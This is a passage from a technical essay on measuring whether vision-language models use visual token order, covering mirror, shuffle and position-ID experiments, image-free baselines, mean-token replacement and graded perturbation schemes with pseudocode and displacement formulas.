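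Left–right accuracy fell to between 48.0 and 50.1 percent in all three models. It had been 90.1 percent in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a little over 72 percent in the two smaller models. Up–down accuracy changed by at most 5.6 points, so the models could still use the image. The token order and position IDs were still correct, but they didn't make up for the missing code.

They then applied the language-model mirrors to the few left–right questions that a model still answered correctly on both the original and the flipped image. The order-and-ID mirror changed 14 of 47 answers in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 13 of 44 in InternVL3-2B, about 30 percent in each.

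| Mirror, with the encoder's width code removed | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Order-and-ID | 29.8% | 29.5% |
| Order-only | 25.5% | 29.5% |
| ID-only | 6.4% | 20.5% |

These rates are far above the 2 or 3 percent seen with the code intact, so Cui and colleagues don't rule out a weak contribution from the language model. The ID-only figure for InternVL3-2B shows that this model is at least somewhat sensitive to its position IDs.

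But 30 percent is hard to interpret. With overall accuracy at chance, many of the surviving questions are probably lucky guesses, and a near-tied answer can flip under any disturbance. The uncertainty is also large, with an interval of 18.7 to 44.0 percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The experiment lacks a comparison with a non-mirror permutation on the same questions. If that permutation flipped as many answers, the 30 percent would reflect instability rather than an ability to tell left from right.

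The removal can also fail in a way that accuracy doesn't reveal. Without its width code, Qwen2.5-VL-3B had accuracy similar to that of the other models, but it answered "left" to 99.2 percent of the questions, and only three usable questions remained to mirror.

### Two tiles, where order does matter

When software cuts an image into tiles, the encoder processes each tile separately. Its position code marks a patch's place within the tile but does not distinguish the left tile from the right one, so the image reaches the language model with incomplete location information.

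Cui and colleagues split images into two side-by-side tiles for InternVL3-2B and left out the usual thumbnail of the whole image. Left–right accuracy dropped from 73.1 to 66.7 percent. Swapping the two tiles lowered it further, to 63.0 percent. The swap also lowered the log-odds of the correct answer by 0.643 on average (interval 0.395 to 0.901), which means it nearly halved the odds.

So this language model uses token order when it has to, but only a little. If it had relied entirely on tile order, it would have reversed its answer whenever the two objects were in different tiles, and accuracy would probably have dropped well below 63 percent. With the default tiling and its thumbnail, mirroring the token order across the whole image changed only 2.8 percent of left–right answers.

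The tile results help reconcile the image results with the video results. Qwen3-VL's encoder doesn't mark when a frame occurred, just as InternVL3's doesn't mark which tile a patch came from, and rearranging the frames or tiles lowers performance. Within a single tile, the encoder has already supplied each patch's location, and mirroring the token order has little effect.

LLaVA-1.5's sharp loss on the synthetic 2DS benchmark fits this account less well, because its encoder position code was also intact. That experiment used a random order-and-ID shuffle, which disturbs far more than a mirror does. Order-only and ID-only runs on 2DS would show which part of the shuffle caused the loss.

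### Masking and shuffling IDs

In *Why Do MLLMs Struggle with Spatial Understanding?*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) edited position IDs in both the encoder and the language model, along one axis or several at a time. They set the IDs to zero ("mask"), permuted them ("shuffle") or gave them all the same constant value. Their language-model edits change only the IDs, and every token keeps its place in the sequence. The results below are for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on What'sUp (positions of household objects), COCO-QA (spatial relations in photographs) and VG Attribution (attributes of objects, with no spatial content).

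| Language-model IDs edited | What'sUp | COCO-QA | VG Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.65 | 87.32 | 90.79 |
| Visual tokens: shuffle x, y | 89.48 | 85.13 | 90.62 |
| Visual tokens: shuffle t, x, y | 81.16 | 81.40 | 87.92 |
| Visual tokens: mask t, x, y | 90.52 | 86.45 | 89.45 |
| Text and visual tokens: shuffle x, y | 80.79 | 76.77 | 90.61 |
| Text and visual tokens: shuffle t, x, y | 2.92 | 0.96 | 1.63 |

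By contrast, masking or shuffling both axes in the encoder left 9 to 10 percent on What'sUp. Zhang and colleagues conclude that spatial understanding depends much more on the encoder's position encoding than on the language model's.

The labels in the first column need some care. In the original table, an asterisk marks edits to both text and visual tokens. The caption describes the remaining rows as edits to text tokens only, but it should almost certainly say visual tokens. The accompanying text describes one of these rows as an edit to visual tokens. Setting every ID in the question to zero would also be unlikely to raise accuracy on What'sUp by four points, because when Shi and colleagues shuffled only the question's IDs, in only the first layer, the probability of the correct answer fell by 53.09 points on multiple-choice questions.

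Even that correction doesn't explain why the score on What'sUp is 81.16 when the shuffle of visual IDs includes t and 89.48 when it doesn't. All visual tokens of a still image share one time ID, so including t should have no effect. Either two random permutations can produce scores eight points apart, or the edit changed tokens it wasn't meant to change. Printing the IDs before and after the edit would have settled both questions.

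The bottom row of the table is the most likely to mislead. What'sUp questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 percent, and a model at 2.92 percent is no longer giving usable answers. VG Attribution collapses as well, although it doesn't test location. Shuffling all three IDs of the text scrambles the word order of the question and instructions, so the result isn't evidence about images. Shuffling only x and y leaves each word's time ID in place, which is enough to preserve most of the sentence, and the model scores 80.79.

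Changing the visual tokens' IDs can also disrupt text processing, even when the text keeps its original IDs. In LLaVA-OneVision, Zhang and colleagues gave all visual tokens the ID of the first token in one run and the ID of the last token in another. What'sUp accuracy was 97.81 percent in the first run and zero in the second, compared with 98.66 percent normally. Both edits erase every ID difference within the image, so the collapse in the second run must come from the changed distance between image and text.

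Permuting IDs within the visual span, as Cui and colleagues did, avoids most of this problem. The text keeps its IDs, and the image as a whole occupies the same range as before, although individual patches still move nearer to the question or further from it. Including a non-spatial task such as VG Attribution is an easy safeguard. If accuracy collapses on that task as well as on the spatial ones, the edit has damaged more than the layout of the image.

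## Baselines without image content

*Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shuffled LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens, and the model lost 0.2 points on POPE and 2.74 on GQA. It's hard to call either loss large or small without knowing how many points the image contributed. If a model scores 61 with the image and 60 without it, shuffling can remove only about one point of benefit, however much the model relies on token order. The experimenter therefore needs a floor, which is the score on the same questions with the image content removed.

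The score expected from random guessing is a poor substitute for a baseline measured without image content, because the wording of a question and its options often gives away part of the answer. *Seeing without Looking* measured this baseline by replacing every picture with a black image. Three of its seven models are shown here, with accuracy in percent before and after the replacement.

| Model | POPE | A-OKVQA | MME |
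|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94 → 50 | 77 → 38 | 80 → 50 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94 → 57 | 84 → 46 | 83 → 56 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 96 → 50 | 90 → 51 | 92 → 54 |

A-OKVQA's multiple-choice questions have four options, so guessing would give 25 percent, yet the seven models reached 38 to 51 percent without image content. POPE and MME ask yes-or-no questions, and their floors are near 50 percent. A model that answers "no" to everything also scores about 50 percent on POPE, so it's worth reporting how often the models gave each answer.

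LLaVA-1.5 scores 94 percent on POPE in this table but 87.3 in Qi and colleagues' test. *Seeing without Looking* used only 300 of the benchmark's questions. The baseline without image content and the other scores should come from the same questions and prompt.

### Ways to remove the content

Every method of removing the image also changes something else about the input.

| Baseline | Removes | Keeps | How it can mislead |
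|---|---|---|---|
| No visual tokens | Content, location, the seats themselves | The text | The question gets earlier position IDs, and the model may handle text alone badly |
| Blank or gray image | Objects and their layout | Sequence length if the size matches, norms the encoder can produce, location in some models | A blank picture is evidence that nothing is there |
| Zero vectors | Content, location, norm | Sequence length, position IDs | No real token has length zero |
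| Random vectors | Content, location, and norm unless matched | Sequence length, position IDs | Vectors of the wrong scale can break the model |
| Another image's tokens | The link between picture and question | Length, norms and location | The other picture may support an answer, right or wrong |
| Mean token | What is particular to one image, if the average covers many | Sequence length, roughly the norm | Hundreds of identical vectors are unusual input |

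If the baseline score without image content is too low, it exaggerates the image's benefit and makes shuffling the visual tokens look less harmful than it was. A baseline that is too high has the opposite effect.

**No visual tokens.** Leaving out the image probably makes LLaVA-1.5's baseline too low. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested it on text-only exam questions. It scored 39.77 percent, while Vicuna, the language model it was built from, scored 53.87 percent. They attribute the gap to the missing visual input, but generating a helpful image for each question raised accuracy only to 40.05 percent. Much of the gap could be damage from LLaVA's later training.

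Another of their experiments supports their claim better. On questions about photographs, replacing the photograph with a written description lowered accuracy from 88.29 to 72.30 percent. An image generated from that description raised accuracy to 84.36 percent, although the generator had never seen the photograph. LLaVA apparently uses the same information better as visual tokens, so missing information about the image doesn't explain all of the accuracy it loses without them.

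**Blank images.** A model asked whether a black image contains a dog can correctly answer "no" from the image itself. This barely inflates the baseline on POPE, where half the correct answers are "no". But on a benchmark of similar questions where 70 percent of the correct answers are "no", a model that reads the black image correctly will score 70 percent.

The kind of degradation also affects how models answer. When *Seeing without Looking* added an "unknown" option to the yes-or-no questions, Gemma-3-12B never chose it for a black image but chose it 78 percent of the time when the picture was three-quarters noise. For Qwen3-VL-32B the figures were 0 and 81 percent. The black image in that study also had a fixed size, but the number of visual tokens in Qwen models depends on image size, so a blank should have the same dimensions as the picture it replaces.

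Even when its size is matched, a blank image removes different information in different models. *Replay Before You Reply* infers from the encoders' designs that a blank image's tokens still vary with position in Gemma 3 but not in Qwen2.5-VL. Gemma's language model therefore still receives location information from the blank image, and shuffling the tokens changes its input, while the same shuffle leaves the input unchanged in Qwen2.5-VL.

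One of the paper's experiments fits this account, although the paper didn't measure the tokens themselves. The experiment placed an extra image after the question and let the model predict an answer while attending only to that image and the word "Answer:". With a white image, Gemma-3-12B scored 34.8 points higher than with the word alone, so the white image's tokens had stored information about the original picture and question. The three Qwen2.5-VL models gained at most 2.2 points from uniform images, but 21.1 to 33.4 points from noise images.

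Blank image tokens can improve a model's score. Placing a white image between two copies of the question raised MiniCPM-o 4.5's average on reasoning benchmarks by 1.6 points over repeating the question alone. In an ordinary floor run, which measures performance without image content, the blank image comes before the question, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from encoding anything about the question. If the text comes first, the blank tokens can attend to it, which might raise the floor.

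**Zero vectors.** Qi and colleagues measured lengths of roughly 10 to 1,000 for LLaVA-1.5's visual tokens and 0.3 to 1 for its text tokens. A vector of length zero resembles neither. Its effect in the first layer is easy to work out, because LLaVA-1.5's language model computes keys and values without adding constants. A zero token has a zero key and a zero value, so its attention score is 0 for every query and its weight before normalization is $e^0 = 1$. If the text tokens available to a question word have weights that sum to $T$, then 576 zero tokens leave the text with a share of

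$$\frac{T}{T+576}$$

of that word's attention. The rest goes to vectors that contribute nothing. By the second layer the zero tokens are no longer zero, since they have taken in the text that precedes the image. The model has lost the picture and gained 576 odd copies of its preamble.

**Another image's tokens.** Substituting tokens from another image avoids unfamiliar vectors, and the location information in each token still matches its position in the sequence. The simplest version reassigns the images among the questions so that no question keeps its own image. POPE includes several questions about each image, so the code should check that the images differ, not just the question numbers.

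When a baseline swaps in another image, a similar scene can still support the right answer. *Seeing without Looking* edited photographs to replace the object in question with an unrelated one, and LLaVA-1.5 still answered that the original object was there 63 percent of the time. Swapping one kitchen for another could preserve much of the same scene context. A very different image could instead lead the model to a wrong answer and lower the score below what the question alone would give. Averaging over several donor images makes the baseline less dependent on any one of them.

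### What foreign vectors do to a model

The Token Replacement Test, from Zhang and colleagues' *Ablate-to-Validate*, shows how much the replacement vectors alone can lower accuracy. It replaces a model's intermediate "thought" vectors but keeps the image and the question unchanged. The table gives accuracy for two models that use these vectors, CoVT and Mirage. The task in HardBLINK is to identify which of three, four or five marked points is closest to the camera.

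| Thought vectors | CoVT, CV-Bench 2D | CoVT, CV-Bench 3D | Mirage, spatial planning | Mirage, HardBLINK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 76.26 | 80.83 | 76.25 | 26.08 |
| First vector repeated | 76.26 | 80.83 | 75.75 | 26.61 |
| Random | 21.39 | 19.00 | 74.75 | 18.82 |
| Random, matched to the model's own | 74.65 | 79.17 | 76.25 | 22.85 |
| Zero | 58.97 | 69.00 | 51.50 | 8.06 |

Matched and unmatched random vectors destroy the content equally well. In CoVT, the matched vectors lowered scores by less than two points, while the unmatched ones lowered them by 55 points on CV-Bench 2D and 62 on CV-Bench 3D. Nearly all of that larger drop must come from the unmatched vectors' wrong statistics. CV-Bench 3D questions have two options, so guessing would score about 50 percent. With unmatched vectors the model scored 19 percent, so it was no longer answering properly.

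On HardBLINK, Mirage with its vectors unchanged scores 26.1 percent, the same as guessing would average across the three versions. Replacing the vectors with zeros lowered the score to 8.06 percent. That drop can't come from losing useful knowledge, because the model was already performing at chance.

None of these scores measures how well the models do without the image, because they could still see it. The paper concludes that these systems often make little use of what their thought vectors contain. The content did matter when Qwen2.5-VL-3B used discrete depth tokens. Random replacements lowered its accuracy from 71.24 to 51.34 percent, while correct depth tokens raised it to 80.64 percent.

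Kim and colleagues tried similar replacements in LLaVA-1.5's image-token positions: zeros, repeated spaces or line breaks, random vectors with and without a matched scale, and all-black or all-white images. Most changed accuracy little compared with using no visual tokens, and some lowered it. They mainly wanted to show that arbitrary vectors couldn't reproduce the gains from a module they had trained.

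Their setup can also be used to check any baseline that replaces image content. The questions can be answered without a picture, so if a replacement lowers accuracy on them, the drop isn't due to lost image content. Running a few hundred text-only questions takes little compute and can rule out a bad replacement before the main experiment.

### Three different mean tokens

"Replaced with the mean" can refer to three different vectors. Let $e_{n,s}$ be the visual token of image $n$ in seat $s$, for images that all have the same grid. It splits into three parts:

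$$e_{n,s} = \mu + p_s + c_{n,s}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average over all images and seats, $p_s$ is the average over tokens in seat $s$ minus $\mu$, and $c_{n,s}$ is the remainder, which depends on the image. The $p_s$ average to zero over the seats, and the $c_{n,s}$ average to zero over the images in any one seat. We denote the average of $c_{n,s}$ over the seats of image $n$ by $\bar c_n$.

| Average over | Result | What it keeps |
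|---|---|---|
| One image | $\mu + \bar c_n$ | The overall content of that image |
| The whole dataset | $\mu$ | Neither this image's content nor location |
| The dataset, at each grid position | $\mu + p_s$ | Location |

The mean of one image's tokens can still contain information about the scene, such as that it is a kitchen, so it doesn't work as a baseline without image content. Taking the mean across images at each grid position removes the individual picture but keeps the average trace of the encoder's position code and regularities of photography, such as sky near the top.

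The dataset mean $\mu$ is the best default for a token-order experiment, but the position-wise mean takes little extra effort and is worth running too before interpreting a shuffle. If the two baselines give different scores, either the repeated vector is disturbing the model or the location information alone is changing its answers.

Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, erased objects from LLaVA-1.5's input by replacing the visual tokens that covered them with the mean of tokens from 50,000 ImageNet photographs. They chose a mean because visual tokens usually have much larger norms than text tokens, and they wanted to preserve those norms and keep the input close to what the model normally receives. Replacing an object's tokens and their immediate neighbors, about 33 of the 576 visual tokens, removed the object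 from 71.79 percent of the descriptions that had mentioned it.

A mean preserves length only approximately, because vectors that point in different directions partly cancel. The exact relation is

$$\lVert\mu\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e\rVert^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert e-\mu\rVert^2 .$$

If variation around the mean accounts for half of the tokens' average squared length, the mean token is only 71 percent as long as the tokens' root-mean-square length. A few very long tokens can also dominate the average, especially when lengths range from 10 to 1,000. The experimenter should report the mean token's length alongside the distribution for real tokens, and can rescale the mean token if the gap is large.

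In *From Patching to Pruning Visual Computation in Vision–Language Models*, Chowdhury, Rupprecht and colleagues (2026) compared a mean, zeros, noise and a randomly chosen real activation as replacements in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. They replaced the outputs of the attention and feed-forward projections at the image positions, starting with the first layer and adding further layers one by one. The mean preserved accuracy most consistently. Zeros and noise reduced accuracy more straight away, especially on ScienceQA. Real activations sometimes did as well as the mean, depending on which one was drawn.

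This is good evidence that a mean has fewer side effects than zeros or noise, but weaker evidence about floors, which have to remove the image completely. The original image tokens were still present in the model because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, and Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a replacement that would keep accuracy high.

Their practical advice does carry over. Means from 100 examples worked about as well as means from 500. They also weighted each example equally so that large images with many tokens wouldn't dominate, but this makes no difference in LLaVA-1.5, where every image has 576 tokens.

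In the notation of the earlier pseudocode, the edit is `x[seats] = mu`. Qwen3-VL needs another step, because DeepStack would otherwise add features of the real image in the first three layers. Those features need means of their own. Two quick tests can then confirm that the content is gone:

- Two different pictures of the same size, with the same question, must give the same logits.
- Shuffling the copies of $\mu$ must leave the logits unchanged.

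The position-wise mean should pass the first test but will usually fail the second, because its tokens differ from seat to seat.

### Shrinking the image instead of removing it

In some experiments, removing most of the visual tokens hardly changes accuracy. Qi and colleagues averaged LLaVA-1.5's 576 tokens down to 256, 64, 16 and one, retraining the model each time. Accuracy on GQA, CV-Bench 2D and POPE fell by at most 8.5 percent.

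That single token is an average over one image, so the result shows how much content such an average can hold. The token would therefore make a very bad floor for measuring performance without image content. The retraining also limits what the result implies about the original model, which never learned to answer from one token. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmarks may not test spatial detail well enough.

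*Seeing without Looking* deleted a random 75 percent of the visual tokens after the projector, without retraining, and the POPE scores of LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL-4B fell by only about 3 percent. Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B scored slightly higher with a quarter of the tokens removed, although with 300 questions, one extra correct answer raises the score by a third of a point.

Blacking out three-quarters of the picture itself had a much larger effect than removing tokens. It lowered LLaVA-1.5's POPE score from 94 to 76 percent, 18 of the 44 points between the intact score and the floor. Removing tokens does less damage partly because each surviving token also carries information from other patches. The surviving tokens are also scattered over the whole picture, while the black area hides one large region.

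Dropping some visual tokens leaves too much image content to serve as a baseline without it. It also doesn't test order, because the remaining tokens stay in raster order.

### Finding the questions that need the image

An overall floor can hide a mixture of questions that depend entirely on the picture and questions that don't need it. Xing, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Where do Large Vision-Language Models Look at when Answering Questions?*, measured the dependence one answer at a time. They took the answer $a$ that the model gave to question $Q$ about image $I$, and compared its probability with the probability of the same answer for a fully blurred image $\tilde I$:

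$$\mathrm{LLR} = \log P(a \mid I, Q) - \log P(a \mid \tilde I, Q).$$

If blurring an image barely reduces the probability of a model's answer, the model would have been about as likely to give that answer without the picture. On MMVP, a benchmark of 300 questions about images that CLIP finds hard to tell apart, blurring reduced the probability by less than 30 percent for 25.3 percent of LLaVA-1.5's answers. For Cambrian, a model with several vision encoders, the share was 3.3 percent. Even a benchmark built to test vision can therefore contain many questions that one particular model answers almost regardless of the image.

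The measure applies to whatever answer the model gave, right or wrong, so it captures how much the answer depends on the image, not whether the image helped. A shuffle is most informative on questions where the ratio is high and the model answers correctly without the shuffle. Neo and colleagues used a similar filter, keeping only pictures in which the model named the object correctly but failed once noise covered it.

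Some questions pass the filter only because the model happened to guess right with the image and wrong without it. Any later disturbance may undo the lucky guess, so the filtered results should appear beside those for the full set.

### The share of the benefit lost to shuffling

With a floor in hand, the loss from shuffling can be expressed as a share of what the image was worth:

$$L = \frac{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{shuffled}}}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

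$L$ is 0 if shuffling leaves the score unchanged and 1 if it removes all of the gain from the image. A value above 1 means that the model scored lower with the shuffled image than with no image, which suggests that the shuffled image misled the model or disrupted it. A negative value means that shuffling raised the score.

For POPE, the measured floor of 50 for LLaVA-1.5 comes from the smaller set of 300 questions, but it is also what any constant answer would score on a balanced benchmark. Qi and colleagues' result then gives

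$$L_{\text{POPE}} = \frac{87.3-87.1}{87.3-50} = \frac{0.2}{37.3} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Including the image raised the POPE score by 37 points, and shuffling removed almost none of that gain. This rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the benchmark barely needs the image, but a rough impression of the image may be enough.

For GQA the floor has to be assumed, and the result depends on the assumption.

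| Assumed GQA floor | Benefit of the image | Share lost to shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31.36 | 8.7% |
| 40 | 21.36 | 12.8% |
| 50 | 11.36 | 24.1% |

A loss of 2.74 points is about 13 percent of the benefit from the image if the model scores 40 without image content, and nearly a quarter if it scores 50. Even the smaller share is hard to describe as ignoring order. One extra run without image content would measure the score that is assumed here.

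The ratio becomes unstable when the floor is close to the intact score. In Kim and colleagues' ScienceQA results, LLaVA-1.5 scored 54.54 percent with the images and 48.64 percent without them, a difference of 5.9 points. If shuffling lowered the score by one point, the share lost would be 17 percent, compared with 2.7 percent for the same drop on POPE. The ScienceQA share would rise to 26 percent if the floor were two points higher and fall to 13 percent if it were two points lower.

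In general, raising the floor by a small amount $\delta$ increases $L$ by about

$$L \cdot \frac{\delta}{A_{\text{intact}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The same error in the floor therefore matters more as the image's benefit shrinks. The ratio is undefined when the benefit is zero, and its sign reverses when the benefit is negative, so a harmful shuffle appears to help. Experimenters should always report the three scores behind the ratio, and omit the ratio if the confidence interval for the image's benefit includes zero. In that case, the benchmark can't show whether the model uses token order, whatever the shuffled score is.

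## Perturbations graded from local to global

A full shuffle disrupts letters, objects and the layout of the scene at once, so if accuracy falls, the experimenter can't tell which disruption caused it. A graded series repeats the test with tokens moved over increasing distances, from swaps between neighbours to the full shuffle. Plotting accuracy against distance gives a curve, and the point where it drops shows the scale at which order matters.

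A full shuffle can't show whether a model depends on fine token order or only on coarse layout. Suppose two models each lose ten points on a benchmark under a full shuffle. If one loses nine points when only neighbouring tokens are swapped, it depends on fine order. If the other loses nothing until tokens move across half the image, it needs only the coarse layout. It still makes sense to run the full shuffle first, because a task whose score doesn't drop under it will rarely need the milder shuffles.

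### The steps as algorithms

Two operations produce every step. One shuffles the tokens within each group of seats and leaves the groups where they are. The other moves whole groups and leaves the order inside each group intact. On LLaVA-1.5's 24 × 24 grid, with `perm[s]` again naming the token that moves into seat `s`:

```
# r = s // 24 (row),  c = s % 24 (column)
# groups(label) = sets of seats that share a label,
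#                 each set listed in raster order

within(label):
    for G in groups(label):
        perm[G] = random reordering of G

intact(label):
    P = groups(label)
    q = random permutation of 0 .. len(P)-1
    for k in 0 .. len(P)-1:
        perm[P[k]] = P[q[k]]

neighbour swaps:   within(s // 2)
runs of 16:        within(s // 16)
within rows:       within(r)
4 x 4 windows:     within((r // 4, c // 4))
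whole columns:     intact(c)
whole rows:        intact(r)
4 x 4 blocks:      intact((r // 4, c // 4))
full shuffle:      within(0)
```

Each permutation can go into an order-and-ID, an order-only or an ID-only change. The predictions further down assume the order-and-ID form.

Neighbour swaps exchange the two tokens in each fixed pair with probability one half. Some text studies instead go through the sequence in order and randomly swap each token with the next, which can move one token several places. In one published example, "The" becomes "heT".

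Runs of 16 are a problem on this grid because 16 doesn't divide 24. One run in three contains the last eight cells of one row and the first eight of the next, so a "local" shuffle can move a token from the right edge of the picture to the left edge. Runs of 8 or 12 avoid this.

The side of a window or block can be any divisor of 24. Shuffling within windows of side 1 changes nothing, and a window of side 24 gives the full shuffle. Shuffling blocks disrupts more of the order as the blocks get smaller, from side 12, which rearranges the four quarters of the image, to side 1, which gives the full shuffle. Running several sizes of each yields two curves that meet at the full shuffle. The window curve shows the effect of losing fine order first, and the block curve shows the effect of losing coarse order first.

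### How far the tokens move

The simplest measure of reach is the mean *seat displacement*, the average number of seats between a token's old place and its new one. In a randomly ordered run of $n$ tokens, each token is equally likely to land in any of the $n$ seats. The expected displacement is therefore the average of $|i-j|$ over all $n^2$ pairs of seats. A distance of $d$ separates $2(n-d)$ of those pairs, counting both directions, which gives

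$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d=1}^{n-1} 2d(n-d) \;=\; \frac{1}{n^2}\cdot\frac{n(n^2-1)}{3} \;=\; \frac{n^2-1}{3n},$$

or about a third of the run's length. For runs of 16 this is 5.3 seats, for a row of 24 it is 8.0, and for all 576 tokens it is 192.

The same formula gives the mean displacement for the two-dimensional steps. When whole rows move, each token keeps its column and shifts by a multiple of 24 positions, so the mean is 24 × 7.99, again about 192. In a 4 × 4 window, a token moves 1.25 rows and 1.25 columns on average. The row shifts contribute 24 × 1.25 = 30 positions. For tokens that change rows, the column shifts lengthen some moves and shorten others, and these effects cancel on average. Tokens that stay in their row can still change columns, which raises the mean to 30.3.

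The table also gives expected values for other measures. A neighbour counts as kept only if it is still directly to the right of, or directly below, the same token.

| Step | Seats moved | Rows moved | Columns moved | Right neighbours kept | Lower neighbours kept | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour swaps | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 38% | 50% | 1.000 |
| Runs of 16 | 5.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 | 6% | 3% | 0.999 |
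| Within rows | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 4% | 4% | 0.998 |
| Whole columns | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 | 4% | 100% | 0.998 |
| 4 × 4 windows | 30.3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 4% | 4% | 0.974 |
| 4 × 4 blocks | 188 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 79% | 79% | 0.026 |
| Whole rows | 192 | 8.0 | 0 | 100% | 4% | 0.002 |
| Full shuffle | 192 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.000 |

A change that is local in the image need not be local in the sequence. Shuffling tokens within 4 × 4 windows moves no token more than three cells horizontally or vertically, but the mean displacement in the sequence is almost four times that of a shuffle within rows, which can move a token across the full width of the image. Even 2 × 2 windows displace tokens by an average of 12.25 sequence positions. Sorting these perturbations by sequence displacement therefore gives a different order from sorting them by distance in the image, so the axis label on the curve needs to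 specify which measure is used.

Perturbations with the same mean displacement can also preserve very different amounts of structure. Moving whole rows displaces tokens as far on average as the full shuffle does, but keeps every horizontal neighbour. Reporting only a mean displacement of 192 would therefore not distinguish an image cut into intact strips from one with almost no structure left.

### What each measure tracks

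Seat displacement also equals the change in how many visual tokens a token can attend to. In LLaVA, an order-and-ID change shifts the token's ID by the same amount. The row and column distances measure how far the new cell is from the one recorded in the encoder position code. In the Qwen models, these distances are also the changes in the height and width IDs.

The share of neighbours kept measures only local structure. It's about 4 percent for both row shuffles and 4 × 4 window shuffles, although the window shuffles leave the overall scene roughly in place.

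Rank correlation compares each token's new seat with its raster seat. With $N$ tokens and displacements $d_i$, Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}.$$

Rank correlation with the original order barely separates shuffling whole rows from a full shuffle, so it is a poor substitute for the neighbour counts. However, its sign helps distinguish a complete reversal, which scores −1, from a random order, which scores about 0. Mean displacement gives 288 and 192 positions for these two orders, which makes them look like different degrees of the same perturbation. Rank correlation is also a quick check on a single draw, since a full shuffle of 576 tokens will usually score within a few hundredths of zero.

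Regular orders need these measures too. In *REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models*, Kutscher, Chan and colleagues (2025) compared six fixed paths through a grid of patches, including column by column, a spiral and a snake. On LLaVA's grid, reading column by column would move tokens by 184 positions on average, close to a full shuffle, even though the order isn't random. They trained a separate image classifier on each path, so unlike a graded shuffle, their experiment doesn't test how a model handles an order it never saw in training.

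### Graded shuffles of text

Researchers have used graded shuffles much more on text. Clouâtre, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021), in *Local Structure Matters Most*, tested which kind of measure predicts the damage. They made 49 altered versions of a set of English comprehension tasks by flipping neighbours, moving phrases intact or shuffling everything, at the level of words, word pieces or characters. Their displacement measure divides the mean displacement by the length of the text, so a reversal scores 0.5 and a full shuffle about a third at any length. This makes it useful for comparing vision-language models with different numbers of tokens.

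It predicted the scores poorly, whereas the share of two-character sequences that survived the perturbation predicted them well in every architecture. Part of this may come from vocabulary, because reordering characters breaks familiar words into unfamiliar pieces. Clouâtre and colleagues found that the two effects were closely correlated. Shuffling visual tokens after the projector avoids this problem. *Local Structure Matters Most in Most Languages* (2022) extended the same perturbations to other languages.

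Damage from block shuffling can build up unevenly as the blocks get smaller. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Prompts in Internal Representations of Large Language Models*, Viswanathan, Gardinazzi and colleagues (2025) cut prompts of 1,024 tokens into blocks of 256, 64, 16, 4 or 1 and rearranged the blocks. Before looking at the models, they measured how much of the text each stage preserved. BLEU, which counts shared word sequences, was still 0.99 with blocks of 256, then fell to 0.86 with blocks of 16, 0.42 with blocks of 4 and 0.03 with single tokens. By the formula above, blocks of 256 already displace tokens by 320 places on average, against 341 for the full shuffle. Nearly all of the displacement therefore occurs at the first stage, although most of the BLEU loss comes in the last two.

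They then tracked *intrinsic dimension*, roughly the number of independent directions in which a prompt's token vectors vary. Its peak in the early to middle layers rose with the degree of shuffling. But the curve covering every stage of shuffling comes from one prompt, and the average over 2,244 prompts covers only the intact and fully shuffled versions, so the evidence that the peak rises smoothly is weak.

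*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) used only two levels of shuffling, applied to text that models had generated before giving an answer. It measured how strongly the hidden states of that text and of the answer varied together in late layers, relative to an earlier low point. Shuffling single tokens reduced this measure by 0.228 (interval 0.111 to 0.322), and rearranging four-token blocks reduced it by 0.120 (0.051 to 0.173). Keeping order within four-token blocks therefore preserved about half of what the full shuffle removed, although the intervals overlap. Eliasof calls the milder version a "local-block" shuffle, but it moves blocks across the whole text and keeps order only within them. The same name could describe a window shuffle, which reorders tokens within each block and leaves the blocks in place, so papers should specify the algorithm.

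Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest case for running a series on more than one task in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*. They shuffled language models' written reasoning at several scales and made the models answer immediately afterwards. The table gives accuracy in percent for two of their three models on competition mathematics (AIME 2025) and programming (CodeElo).

| Shuffle | OLMo, maths | OLMo, code | DeepSeek, maths | DeepSeek, code |
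|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.00 | 55.91 | 88.67 | 63.48 |
| Whole lines | 78.00 | 46.31 | 89.67 | 61.03 |
| Words within each line | 72.00 | 3.94 | 90.33 | 65.69 |
| Words anywhere | 77.67 | 0.25 | 89.67 | 27.21 |
| Tokens anywhere | 1.33 | 12.81 | 16.33 | 20.83 |
| Reasoning removed | 0.00 | 7.64 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

On mathematics, both models tolerated the loss of word order and collapsed only when the shuffle broke words into pieces. On code, OLMo collapsed as soon as words moved within a line. The same model therefore has a different critical scale for each task. Chen and colleagues state that shuffling lines lowers scores by less than half a point across all models and domains, but on code it lowered their three models' scores by between 2.45 and 9.6 points.

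These curves don't fall steadily. OLMo did better on mathematics with words scattered anywhere than with words shuffled inside their lines, and better on code with tokens scattered than with words scattered. Some of this is noise from single runs, but the unevenness is also a reason to run the intermediate steps instead of interpolating between the two ends.

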